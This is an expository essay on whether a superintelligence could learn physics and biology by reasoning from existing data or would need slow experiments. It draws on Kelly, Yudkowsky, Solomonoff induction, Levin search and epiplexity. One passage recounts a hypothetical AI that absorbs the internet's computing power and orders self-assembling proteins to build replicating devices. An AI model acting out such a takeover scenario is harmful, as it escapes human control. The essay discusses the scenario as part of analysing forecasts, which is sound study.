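# Whether a superintelligence could work out how the world works by reasoning, or would need new experiments

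## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. People who take the prospect seriously have long disagreed about how it would learn new things about the world. Some expect it to make scientific discoveries mostly by thinking, because the laws of nature can be stated briefly and existing data are already enough to determine many of them. Others hold that new knowledge comes from experiment and trial, and that cells, telescopes and factories limit how fast experiments can run, however clever the experimenter is.

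Suppose, for example, that a machine has read every paper, textbook and data set in biology but has no laboratory. Could it cure a particular cancer? It would have to know which molecules keep the tumour growing, find a drug that blocks them, and be confident that the drug will not poison the patient. Some of that knowledge may already be scattered across papers that nobody has read side by side, and some of it may never have been measured.

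Biologists today cannot get far this way. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of putting a gene from *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Nobody really knows without trying whether the bacterium will make a working protein. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, complains that researchers keep using AI to find drugs that work in animals but turn out not to be safe enough in humans. Both pieces describe what present-day scientists and programs fail to predict. A superintelligence might predict more from the same records, and the dispute is about how much more.

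### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the thinking-first view the unflattering name "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) criticised a web page by the Singularity Institute, an organisation that promoted research on superintelligence. The page described a smarter-than-human AI that absorbs the internet's idle computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, and orders the proteins by email. Two days later they arrive and assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build better devices. Kelly focused on the page's remark that even humans could probably solve the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. He defined thinkism as the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough, and called it "a confusion between intelligence and work."

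He argued that reasoning cannot make up for missing data. Nobody will discover how a cell ages by thinking about the existing literature, because it lacks the measurements needed to decide between explanations. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would, in his view, know nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, however soon an observer wants results.

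In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly argued that simulating the cell, the obvious alternative to experimenting on it, would still require experiments, because a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. Someone must then check it against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. *The Thinkism Fallacy* restates the argument and adds experience, imagination and persistence to the list of things that intelligence cannot replace.

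Kelly expected a superintelligence to speed science up and to ask questions no human would ask, but he denied that discovery would be instant. The line about the collider is a stronger claim than that, and stronger than his argument needs. A single important result from old data would refute the collider claim without refuting the rest of his argument.

Mukunda (2026) made a recent version of the argument in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, which opened with OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. He pointed out that mathematics, coding and weather forecasting all offer plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers, whereas curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He allowed that intelligence might raise the share of experiments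 that succeed, but argued that it cannot get around the need for these slow experiments.

### Thinking in place of experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had set out the opposite view in the same year as Kelly's first essay. In *Changing the Definition of Science*, Yudkowsky (2008) claimed that a superintelligence could reach correct conclusions from "enormously less sensory information than a human scientist" needs. In his example, a machine sees an apple fall for the first time, notices that the distance grows as the square of the time, invents calculus, and generalises to Newton's laws. Because it dislikes how those laws let bodies act on each other across empty space, it looks for alternatives and concludes that general relativity might be worth testing. The machine then has a hypothesis to test and does not yet know whether it is true, a qualification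 that people who quote the example tend to leave out. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) has a better-known version with a webcam. In his account, humans need far more evidence because our minds are noisy and prone to error, so correcting us takes orders of magnitude more data.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later answered the objection about experiments directly, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* begins by conceding much of the objection, since a very fast mind would still end up waiting for results. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the riding to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

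But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the shop hour can shrink too, because more thinking can reduce the need for tests. Earlier observations may already contain the answer, or a cleverer experimenter may find a quicker test. They give the example of space probes. Engineers can't practically launch one, watch it fail and try again, so they think much longer beforehand and put as many experiments aboard as they can. On another page, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they put a superintelligence's speed of thought at 10,000 times a human's or more, and judge that physical tests would probably not hinder it much. At that speed, one day of waiting is equivalent to about 27 years of human thinking. That leaves a lot of time to design the next experiment, but it also means that most of the time between experiments would be spent waiting.

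Kelly also received an early reply, Michael Anissimov's *Think Twice* (2013). Most usefully, it splits the dispute into two questions: how hard is it for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data, and can anyone run experiments faster than humans are used to?

Anissimov uses historical examples to discuss how far a mind can get from given data. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with some thirty bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as intricate for the next 1,400 years. These examples show that people overlook what they could do with what they already have. They don't show that people could have skipped the trials, because a balloon builder with the right idea still has to find out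 which fabrics leak.

He also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture 6 pixels by 7, about 168 bits of information. Those participants already knew Napoleon's face and only had to pick it out from the others they remembered. Someone who had never seen his face could not have learned what he looked like from that picture.

Anissimov suggests running experiments faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, and choosing them better. He writes that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. This ratio is a guess that he doesn't support with any measurements. He concedes that finding out how metabolism works takes experiments and trial and error.

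Kelly accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, and his critics accept that somebody would still have to run experiments. They disagree about how many experiments better thinking would make unnecessary.

### A falling stone, and some vocabulary

Discussing that exchange rate with any precision takes a few terms, and a falling stone supplies most of them. Somebody drops one from a tower and notes how far it has fallen after each second, ignoring the drag of the air:

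| Time (seconds) | Distance fallen (metres) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 44.1 |
| 4 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 122.5 |

The formula *d* = 4.9*t*² replaces the whole table. It is a small *theory*, a short set of rules from which many observations follow. It is also a *compression*, because one line can regenerate a table of a thousand rows. The *description length* of some data is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces them. With real measurements, the program must also store the small differences between the formula's predictions and the data, so a theory compresses the data only if the formula and these differences together take less room than the table.

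A *hypothesis* is any candidate rule, true or false. Here is a rival:

*d* = 4.9*t*² + 0.1(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)(*t* − 4)(*t* − 5)

At each of the five times in the table, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term is zero and the rival formula fits every row perfectly. At six seconds the rival predicts 188.4 metres and the simple formula predicts 176.4, so a sixth measurement would rule the rival out. But anyone could then add a bracket (*t* − 6) to make a new rival that fits all six rows. Because the table alone can never settle which formula is right, a reasoner also needs a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The usual choice is to give shorter hypotheses a higher probability.

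Evidence then shifts the odds. An observation that is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another supplies one *bit* of evidence between them. In general

new odds = old odds × 2^(bits of evidence),

so a hypothesis that starts out 1,024 times less probable than its rival needs ten bits to draw level. Ten bits is tiny next to the millions in a single photograph, and this goes a long way to explain why Yudkowsky thinks humans waste their data. The catch is relevance. If two theories of gravity make the same prediction about the colour of the apple, then the pixels that record its colour supply no bits between them at all.

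More rows of the same kind will also never show whether the 4.9 would change for a feather, in a vacuum or on the Moon. An experimenter could drop a feather or pump out the air to find out. Setting a variable on purpose like this, instead of watching it vary, is called an *intervention*. Observation is sometimes enough, since hail and feathers also fall on their own, but it is less reliable in medicine. If patients on a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or doctors may have given it to the fitter patients. The standard way to find out is to assign the drug at random.

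### Four costs under one word

People on both sides say "data" or "experiments" when they could mean any of four different expenses.

| Cost | What it counts | In the cancer case |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | measurements, or bits | tumour genomes, scans, patient records |
| Computing | operations | searching through explanations and drug designs, running simulations |
| Interventions | separate trials | giving a drug to cells, mice and patients |
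| Serial time | days or years that must pass one after another | waiting to see whether the tumour returns before taking the next step |

The number of interventions and the serial time they take can vary independently. Testing a thousand mice in separate cages takes a thousand interventions, but no more serial time than testing one. In drug development, better selection of candidates can reduce the number of trials without shortening those that remain. *Must AI cure cancer?*, an issue of the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, cites a Goldman Sachs report estimating that a typical drug costs more than $2 billion and takes roughly 10 to 15 years to develop. Of about 100 candidates that companies developed with AI, some 10 percent succeeded, compared with about 6 percent historically. At those rates, a company needs about ten candidates for each success instead of seventeen. With perfect selection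 it would need only one and would avoid almost all the failed trials, but that drug would still have to go through its tests in order, each lasting as long as patients take to respond. This is the difference between Mukunda's hit rate, which better selection improves, and his limit, which it leaves in place.

Kelly thinks discovery is limited by the need for interventions and, above all, by serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. Yudkowsky and Soares think human science already has more than enough observations and is held back by the quality and quantity of its thought. They agree that serial time becomes the bottleneck once thought is abundant, but they expect ingenuity to reduce it. Both sides say oddly little about computing, though searching through every short hypothesis could take more resources than any laboratory.

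In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that regulation and slow, laborious clinical trials will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster pre-clinical research will do nothing about this. She compares medicine to housing, which costs more than ever even though the technology to build it better has existed for decades.

### A blank machine and a well-read one

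People in this dispute also mix up two kinds of machine. A blank machine knows no physics or language and gets its evidence through a camera. A well-read machine starts with everything humanity has written down. Yudkowsky's apple example is about the blank machine. Kelly's example is about the well-read one, which reads all the known literature and then contemplates it. Today's language models are much closer to the well-read machine.

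Conclusions about the blank machine do not carry over to the well-read one. A proof that a few frames of video are too little to derive general relativity from would not show any limit on a machine that can look up general relativity, the orbit of Mercury and the results of decades of collider experiments. If the blank machine succeeded, it would have found a law that humans already know, that fits in a line or two, and that holds in every frame. The well-read machine has to answer questions that nobody has yet answered from the recorded data, and many of them, such as which of a tumour's mutations matter, may have no short answer.

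A machine that has read the scientific literature also has the results of other people's experiments. If it discovered a new drug by reasoning from published trials, that would show that the existing experiments were sufficient for that drug, but not that reasoning can do without experiments.

### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of what AI will do to the world depend heavily on the exchange rate between reasoning and experiment. The scenario Kelly mocked took days. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In their summary for Forethought's newsletter, they call a century of progress in a decade likely even on conservative assumptions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the instant transformation and the idea that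 better-than-human intelligence would add very little. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, with physical limits such as the speed of biological experiments setting the pace.

Building things takes time too. Mukunda cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. But nobody could build the plants until somebody knew what to build. If thinking can replace most experiments, decades of technical change could arrive within months of the first superintelligence, before governments had finished debating it. If it mostly cannot, the same changes would take many years, and outsiders could see them coming as the trials proceeded.

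## How much evidence a short theory needs

Reasoning can replace new experiments only if the existing data contain enough information to pick out the right theory. Yudkowsky argued in the story *That Alien Message* that ordinary data contain far more than enough. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars across the galaxy start to change brightness, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Scientists record the changes as a string of ones and zeros.

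The string is very repetitive. It falls into groups of 32 bits, and the second group differs from the first in only 7 places. After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the string starts to resemble its beginning, as the data for a picture does when a new row starts. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when the string is 4,194,304 bits long (32 × 512 × 256), or about half a megabyte.

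After years of work on this first picture, the scientists have two main theories. It could be a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it could be a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. The scientists distrust theories fitted to the whole picture, so they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224.

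A second picture arrives ten years after the first. The automaton theories fail within its first 128 bits, and the five-dimensional objects seem to have moved a little. Physicists write equations for the motion. The third picture forces a major revision, because two pictures can give an object's speed, but it takes a third to show whether that speed is changing. The fourth adds little, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as the scientists expect.

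Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. He writes that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps ranked below Newton's. The superintelligence might need only one frame if it showed a blade of grass bending under its own weight.

The plot is no evidence for this, since Yudkowsky decided what his scientists would find. Even in the story, they do not work out all of the alien world's physics from pictures. Their theory is still incomplete millennia later, and they make progress by getting into the aliens' computer network and reading physics papers, which report the aliens' own experiments. The argument that can be checked is in the limits he states after the first part of the story.

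### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can teach only a finite amount. He says each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability assigned to the remaining hypotheses.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability *p* predict that the next bit will be 1, and all the others predict 0. With probability *p* the bit is a 1 and the reasoner discards the others, which hold 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it is a 0 and the reasoner discards *p*. The expected loss is therefore

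*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest when *p* is one half, and then equals one half. If *p* is 0.99, a surprise would wipe out 99 percent of the probability, but surprises come only once in a hundred times, so the expected loss is about 2 percent. A bit that everybody could have predicted teaches almost nothing.

Thirty bits of evidence, each ruling out half of the remaining hypotheses, can pick one hypothesis out of a billion. A reasoner who ruled out only a quarter each time would need about 72 bits. Yudkowsky thinks human scientists do incomparably worse than either, and that people who hear there is a limit to how much can be inferred from evidence wrongly assume it is close to what they are used to. He uses Solomonoff induction to show where the limit is.

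### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published this method of prediction in 1964. No computer could carry it out in full, because it requires running every possible program. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes it as combining two old principles: keeping every explanation that fits the data, and trusting the simpler ones more.

The data are a string of bits, and every computer program that prints bits counts as a hypothesis about where the string came from. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is also the probability of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Every program must mark its own end, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.

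As each bit of data arrives, the method discards the programs that printed something else. To predict the next bit, it adds up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 and compares them with the weights of those that print a 0:

probability of a 1 = (weight predicting 1) / (weight predicting 1 + weight predicting 0).

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. A 5-bit program prints 01 over and over, and an 8-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless ones. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the method gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, that single bit rules out the shorter program and leaves all the weight on the longer one.

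The method also covers processes that involve chance, such as radioactive decay. Each hypothesis is then a program that calculates the probability of the next bit, and its weight still depends on its length.

### A limit on the total error

If some program of *K* bits prints the data exactly, Solomonoff induction predicts the wrong bit at most *K* times, even if the data go on for ever. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*) and is never discarded, because it never gets a bit wrong. Whenever the method predicts the wrong bit, programs with at least half of the remaining weight also predicted that bit, and the method discards them. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−*K*), so it can halve at most *K* times.

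When the data involve chance, the fair comparison is with someone who knows the true probabilities. If the real chance of a 1 is 70 percent and the method gives 58 percent, its error on that bit is 0.12. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives the limit for binary data, which Solomonoff proved in 1978:

expected sum of squared errors ≤ ½ × ln 2 × *K* ≈ 0.35*K*.

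Here *K* is the description length of the true process, and there is also a constant that does not depend on the data.

If a process fits in one kilobyte, *K* is 8,000 bits and the squared errors add up to at most about 2,770. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so on average the method can be that far off on at most 277,000 bits, or about 35 kilobytes. This limit is the same whether the method is predicting one film or a century of film.

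A photograph is much bigger than 35 kilobytes. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) gives file sizes for the Blue Marble, the picture of the whole Earth taken from Apollo 17. It is 27 megabytes uncompressed, 12.9 megabytes with lossless compression, and 1.1 megabytes as a good-quality JPEG, which drops fine detail. Thirty-five kilobytes is about a thirtieth of the JPEG. It is also about 17 of the 256 rows in Yudkowsky's alien picture, of which the students had 32 to work with.

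No other method could do much better, because, as Hutter notes, for most processes a number of errors proportional to *K* is unavoidable. If the process behind the data is a kilobyte long, then Yudkowsky is right that one picture could contain enough bits. But the limit applies only to the total number of errors, not to when they occur, so it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the next bit.

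### The length of the laws of physics

One commenter in the online debates about the falling apple estimated that general relativity, or a quantum field theory, would take up less than a kilobyte. Another estimated that a Python program for general relativity would take a few thousand bits if speed didn't matter, and argued that very few programs that short could fit the data in a video.

Yudkowsky himself gave a lower figure in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), where he put the complexity of the whole universe at "500 bits", or however long the true laws are when written out. He meant the number as a placeholder, and it is probably too small. The standard model, the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity, has about 20 constants that physicists have to measure. If each takes 20 to 30 bits, as another commenter suggested, the constants alone need 400 to 600 bits.

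Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, made a more careful estimate, though he still called it a rule-of-thumb guess. He allowed one page for the equations and constants of the standard model and gravity, one for the meaning of the symbols, and one for the underlying mathematics. He estimated that turning these into a working program would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and conjectured that the shortest possible program might be a tenth of that length.

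The last column of this table applies the same calculation as before to each estimate.

| What the program contains | Estimated length | Most data with errors of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All physical law (Yudkowsky's placeholder) | 500 bits | 2 kilobytes |
| General relativity alone | under 8,000 bits | 35 kilobytes |
| Standard model and gravity, shortest program | 16,000 bits | 69 kilobytes |
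| Standard model and gravity, ten-page program | 160,000 bits | 690 kilobytes |
| Relativity, quantum theory and a megabyte of rules linking them to the pixels | 8 million bits | 35 megabytes |

Every row except the last describes only laws. General relativity, for example, relates the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in them. It does not describe the apple, the light or the webcam, so a program containing only this theory could not print a single frame.

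### The rest of the film

The *K* in Solomonoff's limit is the length of the shortest description of the whole process that produces the data. For a film of an apple, the process includes the lens, the sensor, the file format, the light, the tree and the position of the camera. Hutter makes the same point about theories of everything, using a video camera as his example of an observer. Besides the laws, a complete theory must specify how the universe began, where the observer is, what the observer can perceive, and how any random events turned out.

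Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion. But in quantum theory, random events have occurred since the beginning of the universe, and he says that recording their outcomes adds a huge amount to an otherwise elegant theory. *Complexity and Intelligence* similarly concludes that if every possible quantum history exists, finding our Earth among them takes about as many bits as listing the positions of its atoms.

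Solomonoff's limit counts only the program that calculates the probabilities, so treating the details of the scene as chance could keep *K* small. But then even a perfect predictor would know only the odds of seeing a branch in one place or another. A program that had to produce the actual branches would be longer.

The Blue Marble shows how much longer. The picture is 216 million bits uncompressed and 103 million with lossless compression. A better program might shrink it further, but it would still have to encode the shapes of those particular clouds. If *K* were 103 million, the guarantee would allow 103 million wrong guesses in 216 million bits, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, so it would be worthless for that picture however short the laws of physics were.

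The last row of the table comes from a commenter who thought the apple claim plausible and tried to allow for all this. He guessed that the rules linking physics to pixels would take a megabyte, and that the program would also need some data on local conditions. The laws would then be a tiny part of the program, and the limit would be 35 megabytes, a bit more than one uncompressed photograph. He thought a gigabyte of video might be enough, which is very little data by the standards of science but much more than three webcam frames.

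A superintelligence could perhaps learn a short law without also learning the unrelated details in the data. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied cases in which a short rule determines only some of the bits, as a law of motion might determine the position of an apple but not the leaves behind it. Their example is a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but Solomonoff's limit also includes the complexity of the process that makes the films, which nobody knows how to describe.

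They proved that the squared errors on the rule's own bits still add up to a finite number, but the ceiling they found for that sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule. For a rule of 8,000 bits, the ceiling has more than 4,800 digits, and they do not know whether a much lower one exists. For rules that answer yes or no and that a program can compute within a fixed time limit, they found a ceiling that grows roughly as the cube of the length. For 8,000 bits, that is about half a trillion, before some further factors. The method might learn far faster in practice than these ceilings guarantee, but nobody has proved that 35 kilobytes would be enough to learn a kilobyte of law from a cluttered scene.

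### Predicting well without finding the law

Solomonoff's limit applies to predictions, and a machine can predict a film very well without settling on the true theory behind it. Hutter states that his results are about predicting the next symbol, not identifying the right model.

Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight from the start, so general relativity is already under consideration before the first frame arrives. This makes Yudkowsky's apple claim look odd. The more important question is how much weight general relativity has. Suppose a program in which things fall with constant acceleration is 1,000 bits shorter than one that uses general relativity. The shorter program starts with 2^1000 times the weight, and general relativity needs 1,000 bits of evidence to catch up, but frames provide no such evidence when the two programs predict the same pixels.

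The apple's fall provides little evidence. In a picture 1,000 pixels high, it takes about 10 bits to state the apple's height to the nearest pixel, so three frames supply 30 bits. Even if all 30 counted in favour of relativity, they would improve its odds by a factor of about a billion, which is far less than 2^1000. The rest of the evidence would have to come from elsewhere in the picture, such as Yudkowsky's bent grass. The blogger titotal has examined whether this is physically possible.

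A longer theory can still be the better choice if it explains more. If the data also covered the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight, the constant-acceleration program would need a patch for each, and eventually general relativity would be the shorter way to describe everything together. A machine with varied data therefore has an advantage over one with a lot of data of the same kind.

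### Data that repeat themselves

Counting megabytes exaggerates how much a camera has recorded, because much of the data is redundant. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so lossless compression cuts the Blue Marble to less than half its size. In a film from a fixed camera, each frame is also nearly a copy of the one before. Yudkowsky writes that a redundant message cannot convey more than its compressed version, which is why his fictional scientists learn almost nothing from the later pictures.

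Hutter considers a film that shows the same image forever. If the image takes a million bits to describe, then *K* is about a million, and the original limit allows a correspondingly large number of errors. Yet anyone who has seen the image once or twice can guess what comes next. Hutter gives a sharper limit, in which the errors still to come depend on how many more bits it would take to describe the process to someone who already has the past data. After the first image, almost no more bits are needed, however long the film runs.

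### The choice of language, and what the machine already knows

All these lengths depend on the programming language used. The few thousand bits for general relativity don't include the code for Python itself, which provides arithmetic and list handling. A different language could have general relativity, or a false theory of gravity, as a single built-in command.

A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference stops mattering with enough data, but when data is scarce it can determine which theory is shortest. Hutter concedes that predictions for strings shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary. Three frames of a film may be millions of bits long, but only a few dozen of those bits bear on gravity, far fewer than any translator would need.

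Hutter's remedy is to give the machine all existing scientific knowledge first and measure the length of each hypothesis relative to that knowledge. The lengths then depend much less on the language, and new theories become shorter because they can refer to old ones. If the next theory in physics took only 300 bits to explain to a machine that knows the present ones, the limit on badly predicted data would fall to about 1.3 kilobytes.

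But those 1.3 kilobytes have to come from observations for which the present theories and the new one make different predictions, and a collider's archive may hold petabytes of data without any such observations. If the archive does contain a kilobyte or two of them, the evidence for the theory already exists, but the machine still has to find the right 300-bit theory among 2^300 possibilities, which is far too many to try one by one.

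## The computing cost of finding the theory

General relativity took less than 8,000 bits in one of the earlier estimates, and there are about 2^8000, or 10^2408, programs of that length. If each of the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe had tested 10^43 programs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested more than 10^140, enough to cover every program up to about 467 bits. They would have found the 300-bit addition to known physics, but not a theory as long as Yudkowsky's 500-bit placeholder for the laws of the universe.

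The data can therefore determine a theory that nobody could ever reach by trying candidates in turn, a cost that Solomonoff induction ignores.

### Levin's search

Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance. A search that ran each candidate to the end before starting the next would soon get stuck. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that avoids this by working in rounds. In round *i*, it runs every program of length *l* for 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice as many steps. In round 10, an 8-bit program gets 4 steps and a 3-bit program gets 128. Whenever a program stops, the search checks whether its output matches the data. If nothing matches, the next round gives each program twice as many steps.

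The shares 2^(−*l*) add up to at most 1, as in Solomonoff's method, so round *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps. A program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps will finish in the first round that allows it that long. Adding up all the rounds until then gives

total steps < 4 × 2^*l* × *t*.

The table shows this limit for a program that needs a billion steps to reproduce the data.

| Length of the program | Programs of that length | Limit on Levin's search (steps) |
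|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^6 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 50 bits | 10^15 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 5 × 10^39 |
| 300 bits | 10^90 | 8 × 10^99 |
| 8,000 bits | 10^2408 | 7 × 10^2417 |

For comparison, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. With 10^26 operations, Levin's search would reach programs of about 54 bits.

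Levin's method is nevertheless the best possible in one sense. The programs it runs can include methods of discovery, which take the data as input and print a theory, and Levin's search is slower than any such method by at most a constant factor. But that factor is about 2^*l*, where *l* is the method's length in bits. The search would find a 40-bit method, though a program that could do a competent scientist's work is presumably much longer.

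### Short rules that look like noise

A cleverer search might be expected to find any short rule eventually, but cryptographers rely on the opposite. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that looks like coin tosses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. Let *G* be the generator, *k* the length of the key in bits, and *D* any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *k*. Then

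|Pr[*D* accepts *G*'s output] − Pr[*D* accepts true coin tosses]|

must shrink faster than 1/*k*^*c* for every *c*. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that this is the same as requiring that no such program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

The code for a good cipher and its 256-bit key might fit in a kilobyte, so a terabyte of the cipher's output could be described in at most 8,000 bits. Solomonoff induction would make at most 8,000 mistakes on that output and predict the rest perfectly. All the computers on Earth together would do no better than chance, because there are about 10^77 possible keys, too many to try. A second terabyte wouldn't help, since the first few hundred bits already single out the key.

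Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though much of internet security relies on the assumption that they do. If they do, there are short theories that no feasible reasoner could find, however much output it had.

The known laws of physics do not behave like a cipher, since people found them with pencil and paper. This is weak evidence about the undiscovered laws, because people would probably not have found any that did. Another reason to doubt that the remaining laws resemble a cipher is that a cipher's designers deliberately remove every pattern they can, and nobody did that to the laws of physics. Finzi and colleagues give chaotic systems as a middle case. An observer with limited computing cannot predict their exact state far ahead, but can still learn how often each kind of state occurs.

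### Epiplexity

Because the same string can be noise to one observer and a simple pattern to another, Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that depends on how much computing the observer has. They start with description length but allow only programs that run within a time limit *T*. The best such program, *P*\*, is the one that minimises

length of *P* + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using *P*'s predictions.

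The first term, for *P*\*, is the *epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity) of the data, which is the structure this observer can learn. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random. For the terabyte of cipher output, an observer with any realistic time limit can do no better than a tiny program that treats each bit as a coin toss, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the whole terabyte counts as noise. With unlimited time, the best program is the kilobyte cipher, and there is no noise.

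Nobody can search all the programs to find *P*\*, so the paper estimates epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next symbol, and the simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network reads a million symbols. Its loss starts at 8 bits per symbol, falls in a straight line to 2 bits over the first 100,000 symbols, and stays there. The area above the final level is ½ × 6 × 100,000 = 300,000 bits, which is the estimated structure. The remaining 2 bits per symbol add up to 2 million bits of apparent noise. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and tiny for something trivial, such as one repeated letter, because the loss falls at once. A more rigorous method trains a second network to imitate the first and adds up the differences between their predictions.

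By the older definitions, calculation cannot create information. If a short program prints a string, the string contains no more information than the program, however long the program runs. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for an observer with limited computing time, and use Conway's Game of Life as an example. In this grid, a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life only if it has exactly three. This rule produces moving objects such as the glider, a group of five live cells that shifts one cell diagonally every four steps. An observer with plenty of computing power can predict the grid 4,000 steps ahead by applying the rule 4,000 times. One with less can learn how gliders move and predict that a glider will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal. To predict the rest of the grid, the second observer also needs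 to know about the other common objects and what happens when objects collide, so its model can be longer than the rule that produced the data.

The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same data in different orders. With some orders, the networks had a worse training loss but learned more structure and did better on a different kind of data. The older definitions assign the same total information to every order.

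This supports the thinking-first side better than the falling apple does. An archive that looks partly random to human scientists may contain structure that a machine with more computing could learn without new measurements. But more computing does not always help much. A machine a billion times faster can search for a cipher key only about 30 bits longer in the same time. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

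### How learners avoid the blind search

Real learners, human or artificial, have preferences among patterns instead of going through programs in order of length, and they could not learn at all without those preferences. Suppose someone has seen a rule's answers to nine out of ten yes-or-no questions. Of all the rules that fit those nine answers, half give yes for the tenth question and half give no. If every rule is equally likely, no learner can predict the tenth answer better than chance. This is a simple case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. A learner does well only when its *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the world it is learning about.

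A second way to avoid trying every possibility is to use partial credit for guesses that are close. A bicycle lock with eight dials has 100 million settings, but if each dial clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 80 tries. Many scientific theories similarly make better predictions as they get closer to the truth. A law of gravity with an exponent of 2.1 predicts slightly wrong orbits, and one with 2.05 predicts better ones. Training a neural network depends on this kind of feedback. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then changes the number slightly in the direction that lowers it. This set of directions is called the *gradient*.

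With the falling stone, a learner might start from *d* = 4*t*², which predicts 4 metres after one second instead of 4.9, and 100 metres after five seconds instead of 122.5. Every prediction is too short, so the gradient points towards a number bigger than 4. But the gradient doesn't help a learner that has never considered squaring the time, unless the formula has an adjustable exponent. It also fails completely on a cipher, because a key with one wrong bit produces output that looks no closer to the right answer than the output of a random key.

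Known mathematics shortens the search as well. If a new theory is a combination of 30 ideas from a library of 1,024, choosing each idea takes 10 bits and specifying the whole theory takes 300, even if writing it out from scratch would take 8,000. Einstein, for example, took the geometry of curved spaces from nineteenth-century mathematicians.

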